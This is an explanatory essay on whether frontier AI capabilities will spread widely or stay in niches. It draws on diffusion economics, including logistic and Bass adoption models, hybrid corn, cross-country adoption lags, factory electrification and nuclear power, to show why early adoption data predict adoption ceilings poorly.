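# Will Frontier AI Capabilities Spread Everywhere or Settle into Niches?

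## What would it mean for an AI capability to spread everywhere or stay in a niche?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as drafting a letter, writing a program or steering a car. The best known since late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can answer questions, write, and carry out longer tasks for a user. A small number of companies build the most capable models, and each new generation can do things the last could not. Forecasters disagree about whether these abilities will become as common as electric light or whether many of them will stay within particular firms, trades and countries.

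Since at least the 1950s, economists have studied how inventions spread, and much of their vocabulary carries over to AI. It helps distinguish several meanings of "spreading everywhere". The phrase can mean that anyone could obtain a capability, that most people use it, or that most people are affected by its use.

### The basic terms

A frontier capability is something that only the most advanced AI systems of the moment can do, or can do reliably. An ability that one expensive model had in January may be in a free app by December, and it is then no longer a frontier capability. It is therefore easy to confuse the question of whether a particular ability, such as finding the fault in a large program without help, will become common with the question of whether a few developers will always be the only ones with the newest abilities. Both could happen, since every ability might eventually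 reach everyone while the newest abilities at any given time stay in few hands.

The word "reliably" also matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the software task they complete half the time, a success rate of little use to a firm that needs the task done every time. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that such a measure captures what is technically feasible. Whether deployment is profitable depends on the cost of running the model and the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which is large and hard to observe.

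Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread through a population over time. Adopters seldom use a technology unchanged. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the example of a digital inventory system designed for supermarket chains, which may need major changes before a corner shop can afford it. Diffusion often follows an S-curve. It starts slowly while people wait to see how the early users fare, then grows rapidly, then levels off. The share of possible users at which it levels off is its ceiling. A capability that spreads everywhere has a high ceiling and one that stays in a niche has a low one, regardless of how fast either spreads.

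A capability's adoption ceiling depends on who counts as a possible user. If every operating theatre had a surgical robot, the robots would have reached 100 percent of hospitals but almost none of the population. Much of the vagueness in discussions of niches comes from not saying which group the percentage refers to.

Complements are the other things a technology needs to be useful. The car needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Some technologies need few complements. A farmer can spread a new fertiliser without knowing its chemistry, as WIPO notes, whereas a company that buys advanced robots must also learn to program, maintain and integrate them. AI's complements include skills, data, devices, reorganised work and rules that permit its use.

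The most ambitious claim about AI's spread is that it is a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its standard meaning in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. Such a technology is an input to many sectors, has room to keep improving, and makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. The economists' examples range from steam engines and electric motors to semiconductors and computers. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three tests to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and finds "suggestive evidence" that it passes.

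Calling a technology general-purpose leaves open how far any particular use of it will spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, observe that most technologies have all three features to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in degree. Electricity and information technology are the two clearest cases, but in their American data electricity was more pervasive, while information technology improved much faster, with prices falling at least 100 times as quickly.

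### Access, use and effect

Who can obtain an AI capability, who uses it and how much, and who is affected by it are separate questions. Price, language, internet access, the law and the developer's decision to release or withhold the capability all limit who can obtain it. People can be affected by it without ever using it.

Use of a technology has two dimensions. Breadth is the share of people, firms or countries that use it at all, and depth is how often they use it, for how many tasks, and how much they rely on it. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins. The research institute Brookings argues in a briefing for a March 2026 policy meeting that broad-based growth needs both.

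A chatbot can reach many people even if most of them use it only a little. Google announced in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that its assistant had passed one billion monthly users in August, and many more people could open the app if they wished. How much a typical user does with such a tool is harder to establish. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed American adults in March for the research group Epoch AI, 62 percent of those who had used any AI service in the past week said they had done only one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day. That suggests minutes a week for many of them, though the survey counted tasks rather than time, covered one country, and did not separate AI services. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that such use rose from 8 to 19 percent of adults between March and August. Some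 apps have fewer users who spend more time on them. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had fewer app users than its rivals in January 2026 but the longest average time per daily user, 34.7 minutes, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what the company's tools can do and what typical users do with them, and treats it as a problem for countries to solve. OpenAI earns more when people use its models more, so its view of the remedy deserves some caution, but it is right that people with the same subscription, and so the same access, differ greatly in how intensively they use the model.

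Combining breadth and depth into one total hides the difference between them. Suppose 80 percent of a population uses one tool for six minutes a week, and 2 percent uses another for four hours a week. Both average 4.8 minutes a week per head, but the first tool has probably changed little in anyone's working day, while the second may have transformed an occupation. Published figures do not always separate the two. WIPO, for example, estimates a "technology use intensity" that combines the share of potential users who eventually adopt a technology with how much they use it.

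A capability's effects can spread much further than access to it or use of it. In 2026, AI systems inside individual laboratories found mathematical results that the laboratories then published. The ability to find such proofs stayed inside those laboratories, but any mathematician can build on a published proof, and any engineer can use the methods it justifies, without access to the model that found it.

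An AI system can also affect people who never chose to use it. Imagine that five government agencies use a model to decide which benefit claims to investigate. If the agencies handle ten million claims a year, the model's errors could affect any of the people who filed them. But only a few hundred officials operate the model, so a survey that counted users would make this look like a very small niche.

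### Four possible end states

Breadth and depth together give four places where a capability can end up.

When people say a technology is "like electricity", they usually mean that its use is wide and deep. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American manufacturing sectors, from textiles to metals, adopted electric power at about the same time, and that it became and remained their main source of power. Households followed. People who use electricity this way depend on it for most of their other tasks.

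A technology can also be widely adopted but play only a small role in people's lives, as the microwave oven does. According to WIPO, it was among the products that reached mass adoption in American homes in about half the time washing machines and refrigerators took. But most households that own one use it to reheat and defrost food and still cook on the stove, so counting owners overstates its role in cooking. A chatbot that nearly everyone consulted now and then, mostly for things they used to look up, would also be widespread but play a small role.

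Hybrid corn is an example of deep use in a narrow field. Double-cross hybridisation, which crosses four inbred lines to produce high-yielding seed, spread through American corn farming until it had almost entirely displaced the older varieties. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) cites it as a method of invention that is not very general, because it applies only to corn breeding.

The remaining possibility is abandonment, which can happen even to a technology that works. Concorde flew well and carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 until British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, but few routes and few travellers could bear the cost. People can also abandon a technology after it has spread widely. Steam engines once supplied most of the power in American factories, but electricity replaced them because it did the job better. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that steam's rise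 and fall there took 50 to 60 years. A better successor could replace any AI capability in the same way.

Spreading everywhere and staying in a niche describe how widely a technology is used, and they do not rank technologies by value. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare the light bulb with the microscope. The light bulb reached almost everyone and permanently raised output per hour, but its contribution to growth faded once everybody had it. The microscope is a research tool, which they call an invention in the method of invention, and such tools make further discoveries easier for as long as researchers use them. Few people own a microscope, but nearly everyone has benefited from the medicine that came out of it. Similarly, an AI used by only a few hundred laboratories could matter more than one that everyone uses.

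It can also be hard to tell whether a technology will spread everywhere or stay in a niche while adoption is under way. An observer in 1975 could reasonably have called computing a niche, because only a handful of the 62 American industries that Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked had put more than 5 percent of their capital into computers and software. Some of the others did not invest seriously until after 1985.

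### "AI" is a bundle

AI as a whole will not reach a single end state, because the term covers many capabilities with different users and complements. The uses of electricity also spread unevenly, with lighting reaching almost every building and the electric arc furnace staying in steelworks and foundries.

Using AI to draft text takes little more than a phone and a connection, which most potential users already have, so it can spread widely with little difficulty. The open question is how much people will use it. AI that writes software has fewer obvious users. It could end up heavily used by programmers alone, or spread much further if people who cannot program start asking it for small programs. AI that drives a car needs the vehicle, sensors, maintenance, insurance and permission from each place where it operates, so it could become the normal way to travel in some cities and remain absent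 from others for decades. Few people will ever want to discover a mathematical proof, so that capability may stay with a small number of users even if access becomes free, and its effects would reach others through published results.

A single language model can draft text, write software and attempt proofs, so a person who opens a chatbot gains some access to all three capabilities. But that person may ask for a birthday poem every week and never ask for code, and a survey that records them as an "AI user" doesn't measure which capability has spread. According to Brookings, some surveys count any use of AI, while others count only its use in producing goods or services.

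Scholars disagree about whether a cluster of related technologies can be a general-purpose technology. One widely accepted definition, from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, requires a single, recognisable generic technology. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, argues partly on that ground that they are hard to call general-purpose. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) uses a looser definition that admits clusters. The looser definition fits history better, since "electricity" was also a cluster of generators, wires, motors and lamps. But under that definition, the spread of a cluster doesn't imply that each technology in it will spread.

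### Why forecasters need the distinctions

Forecasts of AI's effect on an economy often assume that it will be widely used, and a simple estimate shows how much depends on that assumption. The estimate multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI could help with, the fraction of that work where firms actually use it, and the percentage it saves in costs there. With invented figures of 20 percent for the first and 15 percent for the last, the gain is 3 percent of output if firms use AI wherever they could, but 0.75 percent if they use the same AI for a quarter of that work.

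Published projections of productivity gains differ for similar reasons. Brookings cites one task-based calculation with an upper bound of about 0.66 percent extra productivity over ten years, and contrasts it with a much larger Goldman Sachs projection based on faster automation and adoption. Economists who agree about what the models can do could therefore still arrive at very different projections.

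Task exposure, the figure most often used as a forecast for jobs, estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Brookings warns that it does not predict net job loss. A clerk whose tasks are 60 percent exposed may work for an employer who never buys the software, or who buys it and gives the clerk other work. The same caution applies to risk, since some dangers grow with the number of people who rely on a system, while others need only one operator with access.

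## Can early adoption data show how far a technology will spread?

Early adoption data give a fair idea of how fast a technology is growing but a very poor idea of how far it will spread, for reasons that follow from the equations of the S-curve. Many technologies have followed such a curve, so forecasters have long hoped to fit one to the first few years of adoption and predict the rest. A column in Communications of the ACM describes the appeal for managers, who could estimate both the size of the final market and the date when growth will start to slow. If this worked for an AI capability, forecasters could tell whether it was heading for 25 percent of people or 90.

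### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(-b(t - t0)))

N(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, and b is the growth rate while adopters are still few. With b = 0.8 a year, adoption at first multiplies by about 2.2 each year, doubling roughly every ten months. The midpoint, t0, is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The curve is symmetrical, so adoption slows down after t0 exactly as it sped up before.

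The logistic curve suits things that spread by contact, such as an infection. Adoption grows at the proportional rate b(1 - N/K), where N is current adoption and K is the ceiling. This rate is close to b at the start, half of b at the midpoint and zero at the ceiling. According to Modis (2007), the curve applies only to something that can multiply and has a niche of finite size. Fitting a logistic curve therefore assumes that a ceiling exists, and the data can only help estimate its level.

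### Adoption by imitation

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in which some people adopt independently and others copy those who already have the product. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the models that grew out of it, write the equation as

dF/dt = (1 - F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, so 1 - F is the fraction still to come. The coefficient p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. The number of users is F times m, the number of eventual adopters, so m corresponds to K in the logistic curve.

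Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, averages that marketing textbooks often quote. At the start there is nobody to copy, and 3 percent of the eventual adopters adopt per year. Once half of them have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22 percent a year. New adoptions peak when the growing pull of imitation no longer makes up for the shrinking number of people left. That happens at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years,

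when about 46 percent of the eventual adopters have adopted.

Published averages for p and q vary widely. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, lists means from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so the usual pair is at the edge of both ranges. With the chapter's averages for developed countries, p = 0.001 and q = 0.51, the peak comes after 12.2 years. A forecaster who borrows coefficients from earlier products could get the date of the peak wrong by six years. The formula for the peak also leaves out m, the eventual number of adopters, so two products with the same p and q peak in the same year even if one ends up with a million users and the other with a billion.

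Bass developed his model for consumer durables such as refrigerators, which buyers seldom give up, whereas a chatbot user can stop at any time. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, point out that diffusion theory also includes maturity and decline, while Bass's equation matches a product's introduction and growth. One extension that Langrené and colleagues describe subtracts the adopters who quit. With the textbook coefficients, if 10 percent of users quit each year and are free to return, use levels off below the size of the possible market, at about 76 percent of it.

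### Adoption by gain

Many economists prefer a rival account, in which adoption doesn't depend on users copying one another. Users differ in how much they would gain from a technology, and each adopts when the price falls below what it is worth to them. The idea goes back at least to Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn in the 1950s, which tied the seed's spread to its profitability.

Suppose the most people would pay for a tool follows a bell curve centered on $30 a month, with a standard deviation of $10. At a price of $50, about 2 percent of them buy it. If the price then falls by $5 a year, the share climbs to 7, 16, 31, 50, 69 and 84 percent, which traces an S-curve even though nobody knows what anyone else has bought.

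In this account, the ceiling on adoption depends on where the price settles. If it settles at $40, adoption levels off at 16 percent and the tool looks like a niche product. If the developer then improves the tool so that everyone values it $10 more, adoption jumps to 50 percent. A forecaster could not have predicted that jump from the adoption data while it was flat at 16 percent.

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) make a similar argument about generative AI and knowledge workers. Generative AI does some combinations of tasks well and others badly, and workers can often meet the requirements of a job with more than one combination. How much a worker gains therefore depends on how well the tool suits their mix of tasks, so two people with the same job title can sensibly make opposite choices about whether to use it.

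Imitation and gain can both drive adoption at once, and a forecaster can't tell which is doing so from a good fit to past data. Langrené and colleagues suggest that rules based on gain may suit businesses better than rules based on imitation. The difference matters for AI because models improve and prices change every few months. Bass's basic model assumes a fixed total number of eventual adopters, m. A later version for products that come in generations gives each generation its own additional adopters, so the total rises in steps.

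### Adopter groups and the "chasm"

Popular writing about technology draws more on the sociologist Everett Rogers than on any equation. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopt. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent are early adopters, the next 34 percent are the early majority, the next 34 percent are the late majority, and the last 16 percent are laggards.

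Adopter categories such as "early majority" are percentages of the people who eventually adopt, which commentators often forget. If 16 percent of a population uses an AI tool and everyone eventually will, the early majority is about to arrive. If only 20 percent ever will, four-fifths of the eventual users have already adopted it and the tool is well into its late majority. Saying that AI has "reached the early majority" therefore involves an unstated assumption about how many people will eventually use it.

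Rogers also named five attributes that affect how readily people adopt an innovation: its advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with users' habits and values, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how visible its results are to others. A free chatbot is easy to try, for example, while an AI system that reviews contracts inside a law firm is harder for outsiders to try or observe. The list helps explain why one product spreads faster than another, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how far either will eventually spread.

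In *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), the consultant Geoffrey Moore argued that a product can stall between two of Rogers's groups, the early adopters and the early majority. He thought early adopters put up with flaws to gain an advantage, while the early majority wants proof from people like themselves. This is a conjecture drawn from Moore's experience with high-technology companies, and Rogers later objected that research showed no sharp breaks between neighbouring groups.

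Adoption could still stall in theory. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how with an example about rioters that applies equally well to firms. If one of 100 firms adopts regardless, another adopts once one firm has, another once two have, and so on, all 100 end up adopting. But if the firm that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, nobody follows the first firm and adoption stops at 1 percent. A survey of the firms' attitudes would have found almost no difference between the two groups.

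*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that imitate others when adoption seems worthwhile. It identifies the networks and thresholds that allow a small minority of willing firms to set off adoption by the rest. The paper explicitly presents its model as a way to explain this mechanism, not as a forecast, which is sensible because no one knows real firms' thresholds.

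### Two curves that start alike

Suppose three AI tools each start with 1 percent of the population. Two of them will level off at 25 percent and one at 90 percent. The table shows the share of the population using each tool, calculated with the logistic formula.

| Years | Ceiling 25%, b = 0.8 | Ceiling 25%, b = 0.9 | Ceiling 90%, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
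| 2 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| 6 | 21% | 23% | 52% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 87% |

After two years, the two tools with b = 0.8 are less than half a percentage point apart, while a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.3 points at that level of adoption. After three years the gap is two points, still close to the margin of error. After six years one tool is at 21 percent and the other at 52, so they are easy to tell apart.

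That comparison makes forecasting look easier than it is, because a forecaster does not know b in advance. The niche tool with b = 0.9 stays within about 0.4 points of the mass-market tool for three years and is slightly ahead for the first two.

The growth rate is b(1 - N/K), where N is the share of people who have adopted and K is the ceiling. When 2 percent of people have adopted, a ceiling of 25 percent slows growth by 8 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent slows it by about 2 percent. That small difference is almost the only sign of the ceiling in the early data, and a slightly different b or a small survey error can produce the same effect.

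The Bass model has the same trouble. Langrené and colleagues rewrite it so that next year's new adopters equal pm + (q - p)S - (q/m)S², where S is the number of adopters so far, m is the eventual number, and p and q are the rates of independent and imitative adoption. A forecaster can estimate pm and q - p from early data, but needs the last term to separate m from p. With the textbook coefficients, that term lowers expected adoptions by only 2 percent when a twentieth of the eventual users have adopted, and by nearly half when half have.

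Surveying more often in the first years would help less than one might expect. Cook reports in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* that a fit using only points before the midpoint may fail completely or give very wide errors, and that a few points spread along the curve are better than many at one end.

### What happened when forecasters estimated ceilings

Marketing researchers have encountered this problem with real products. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) observe in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that the estimated ceiling on adoption is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of the data. The fit therefore tends to suggest that the technology has nearly finished spreading, no matter when the estimate is made.

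Van den Bulte and Lilien then re-estimated the Bass model for twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent. If that ratio held, each doubling of adoption would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40 percent. The estimates drifted even in artificial data generated by the Bass model, so a wrong model cannot be the whole explanation. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could put the ceiling 20 percent too low and the imitation coefficient 30 percent too high. They considered these errors large enough to make long-term prediction with such models problematic.

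Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimated ceilings can drift either way as new data arrive, so a forecaster can't correct them all by adding a fifth. The estimate falls when a product has a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows for, and rises when the skew is in the other direction. Early data come before the tail, so they are a poor guide to which correction to make. Bemmaor and Lee also tried a more flexible model, which predicted the next period better than the Bass model did on real products but lost accuracy faster two and three periods ahead.

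The choice of equation can matter as much as the data. The biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population would never exceed 197 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) attributes the error to the logistic function rather than to Pearl's parameters, because a logistic curve always puts the ceiling at twice the level where growth is fastest. A different growth curve with Pearl's parameters gives 317 million for 2020.

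Estimates of a technology's adoption ceiling depend on which S-curve is assumed. The logistic curve grows fastest at 50 percent of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common S-shape, grows fastest at about 37 percent. If a tool's growth peaks as it passes 10 percent of the population, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 20 percent and the Gompertz curve one of 27 percent. Most diffusion curves are asymmetric, usually with a longer upper part, so the logistic curve will often put the ceiling too low.

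Estimates of the ceiling become good once most of the curve is visible. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) reports a fit to US crude oil from traditional extraction where the data covered 85 percent of the curve and the uncertainty on the ceiling was only 2.8 percent either way. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* uses some 35,000 fits to simulated data to give a rule of thumb for the error, but the rule applies only when the data cover at least half the curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) similarly concludes that curves often fit the past impressively but predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the point of fastest growth to after it. By then the forecast is much less useful, because the question was whether the technology would spread that far.

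*Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, cautions against assuming that past patterns will continue for a new product, because advertising, promotions and imitation change how buyers behave.

Experts who rely on judgement can also predict a levelling-off too early. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the International Energy Agency forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, while they kept growing. The post recommends understanding the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they forecast an outbreak from how quickly a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. For AI, this would mean working out who could benefit from a capability and what obstacles they face, which requires information from outside the adoption curve.

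### Separate curves for people and organisations

Even a visible slowdown can mislead if the data mix groups that adopt at different speeds. Suppose a fast group and a slow group will eventually contribute 30 and 60 percentage points of adoption. The fast group reaches its midpoint in year two with a growth rate of b = 1.5, and the slow group reaches its midpoint in year nine with b = 0.8. Total adoption is 25 percent in year three, 30 percent in year four and 32 percent in year five. This looks like a ceiling of about a third, but adoption reaches 60 percent in year nine as the slow group catches up.

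AI has two such groups, since individuals have taken it up much faster than organisations. Wang, Yi and Harting (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI*, a working paper from the French research centre GREDEG, extend the Bass model to treat them separately. Each population contains several types of adopter, and adoption in one population can encourage adoption in the other. The barriers to adoption shrink as the process goes on, and productivity gains feed back into it. In its simplest form, a model of this kind adds one term to Bass's equation for organisations:

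dFo/dt = (1 - Fo)(po + qo·Fo + s·Fi)

Fo and Fi are the fractions of organisations and individuals that have adopted AI, and s is the strength of the spillover from individuals to organisations. Suppose po = 0.02, s = 0.2 and qo = 0, which means that organisations do not copy each other. If 60 percent of individuals use AI, then 14 percent of the remaining organisations adopt it each year.

Wang and colleagues estimated their model's basic parameters from surveys of individuals and organisations in 45 countries between 2020 and 2025. The strongest accelerator they found was spillover from individuals to organisations, and they could not detect any imitation within either group. The lack of detectable imitation is awkward for a model descended from Bass's, in which imitation drives most adoption. The spillover has a plausible mechanism, since *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues,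 2026) describes AI entering workplaces both through employers and through employees who start using it on their own initiative.

Limits in the data may also explain why imitation did not appear. Wang and colleagues had a panel of only two annual survey rounds, which would probably miss imitation that takes several years to show. Firms' use of AI is also hard to observe. In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues trained a language model just to identify which firms had adopted it.

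In the model, the fastest type of firm reaches 50 percent adoption 5.2 years before the slowest, which accounts for most of the six-year gap between large and small firms in the survey data. A single adoption curve for all businesses would average over these differences. In the simulations, education and training raised adoption most for a given amount of effort, while direct subsidies narrowed the gap between large and small firms most.

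The benchmark calibration, run forward over ten years, forecasts that 50 percent of organisations will have adopted AI by 2029 and 74 percent by 2033. The ceiling problem applies here too, because two years of panel data give little evidence of where adoption will level off. The 2033 figure therefore depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions. Both figures count every organisation that has adopted AI, however little it uses the technology. The 2029 figure is the safer of the two, and surveys can check it sooner.

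## How far and how fast did earlier technologies spread?

The first years of data on a new technology reveal little about how widely it will eventually spread, so forecasters often look at older technologies whose adoption is nearly complete. Economists and historians have good figures going back two centuries for seeds, machines, household appliances and communications. These show that newer technologies reach new places sooner than older ones did. But arriving sooner does not necessarily mean being used more, and some technologies that worked well never became common.

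### Hybrid corn in 31 states

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of diffusion, fitted a separate logistic curve to the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 31 American states. The curves summarize each state's history by the year it reached 10 percent of its ceiling, its growth rate and the ceiling itself. The table's third column is calculated from the growth rates.

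| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 12% to 88% of its ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 9 | 65% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 8 | 80% |

Profit explains much of this pattern, including when each region started. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, because a plant suited to Iowa's growing season might do badly in Alabama's. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that seed companies generally went first to the areas where farmers grew the most corn per square mile. Southern farmers were late largely because they had no good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s.

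Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the old varieties almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels on an acre that had produced 50, but only 3 to 4 on an acre that had produced 20. Farmers with high yields and large cornfields switched fastest. Almost nobody, even in this group, planted a whole crop of hybrids the first time.

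Adoption ceilings were also higher where hybrids were more profitable. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of the corn acreage, because the seed was profitable only on irrigated or better land. Griliches also tried and failed to explain the differences between states using indexes of living standards. That supports the view that people adopt a technology when they gain enough from it, though poor farmers and poor corn land so often went together that the data cannot fully separate their effects.

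The estimated ceilings changed over time. In 1957, Griliches chose each one by eye, trying different values until the points formed a straight line on logistic graph paper. This gave ceilings of 53 percent for Louisiana and 60 percent for Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later, Griliches expected the South to reach 70 to 80 percent and warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would change the ceilings again.

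### Arrival in other countries

Technologies took much longer to spread between countries than between states. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years, with lags ranging from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 for the internet.

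For many countries, nobody recorded the year in which a technology arrived, so the economists infer it from the shape of the curve of its use over time. Growth is fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows, so if two countries are otherwise similar, the one whose growth is slowing more sharply probably started later. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and this estimated start. The height of the curve, adjusted for national income, measures intensity of use, meaning how widely and how heavily the technology is used.

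Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags shrank everywhere, and fastest in poorer countries, while the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened. They estimate that a technology invented a century after another would have a lag about half as long in Western countries and about a third as long in the rest of the world. But non-Western countries used the average technology only 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. A growth model that included both trends reproduced about three-quarters of the widening in the income gap between the two groups since 1820.

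In 2026 WIPO extended this work to 31 technologies, adding three generations of mobile network, solar and wind power, and electric vehicles. Its report gives average lags of almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and under 20 for the mobile phone. The WIPO working paper behind the report gives 51, 39 and 14 years. The table uses the working paper's figures, and the last column compares intensity of use in developing economies with that in advanced ones.

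| Technology | Invention year used | Average lag (years) | Intensity in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 72% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 99% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
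| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

WIPO reads the figures for 3G, 4G and wind as a sign that the gap in use has begun to close, and suggests that generative AI could follow the same path because it too runs on existing networks. The evidence for wind is stronger than for the mobile networks because it measures electricity generated. For 3G and 4G, the working paper measures access, counting everyone who lives within range of a signal whether or not they own a phone. The data for the internet and mobile phones are closer to a measure of use, and they still show developing economies at less than half the intensity of advanced ones.

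The estimates are also rougher than a single average suggests. WIPO discarded 43 percent of its country-technology pairs because the results were implausible or imprecise, and for 2G networks it kept only 23 of 110 countries. It counted a lag as implausible only if the estimate placed the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, so the averages still include some slightly negative lags.

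### Household appliances

Within a single rich country, too, newer products have spread faster. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) used the growth rate of the logistic curve to measure how fast 31 electrical household durables spread in the United States between 1923 and 1996.

According to WIPO's summary, a product of the mid-twentieth century could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved. The study attributed the acceleration partly to rising incomes, low unemployment and changes in where and how people lived. Some products also benefited from existing infrastructure, as television sets did from broadcast networks. Because the acceleration depended partly on economic conditions, it may not continue through a recession.

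### Factories and the electric motor

Electric motors began driving factory machinery in the early 1880s. By 1900 they still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The economic historian Devine (1983) estimated that steam engines provided around 80 percent. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929, 45 years after the first factory use, motors made up about 78 percent of drive capacity.

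The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. As History News Network summarises it, one huge engine drove every machine in a steam-powered factory at the same speed through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the production line on several floors around the engine. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large motor kept the shafts, the belts and the cramped building, and saved little. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, an engineering history, notes that where steam was already established, motors could hardly compete on the cost of energy and had to do something that steam could not easily do.

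Electricity eventually allowed factories to power each machine with its own motor. Factories could then occupy one storey, with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required new buildings, new layouts and workers trained in new routines, and few owners would scrap a steam factory with years of use left. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the marked acceleration of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

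Most of the gain from electricity went to factories that rebuilt around it, not to those that only bought a motor to turn the old drive shaft. A 1910 survey asking factories whether they had any electric motors would have found many that did, but it would not have distinguished between the two groups.

### Three technologies that stopped short

Nuclear power spread much faster at first than the electric motor, but it stalled, while the motor eventually reached near-complete adoption. Nuclear power supplied about 2 percent of the world's electricity at the start of the 1970s and about 16 percent by the late 1980s, which looks like the steep part of an S-curve. In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of reactors worldwide by 2000, but the world had about 350. Nuclear power's share peaked at around 17 percent in the mid-1990s and fell to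 about 9 percent by 2024, because total generation more than doubled while reactor output grew only modestly.

Cost and politics limited how far nuclear power spread. Reactors take many years to build, and delays are expensive because owners pay interest on borrowed money long before they sell any electricity. Coal and gas plants were quicker to build. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened public opposition and led regulators to tighten requirements. France, where a state-owned utility ordered a few standard designs in large numbers, went further than most countries and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

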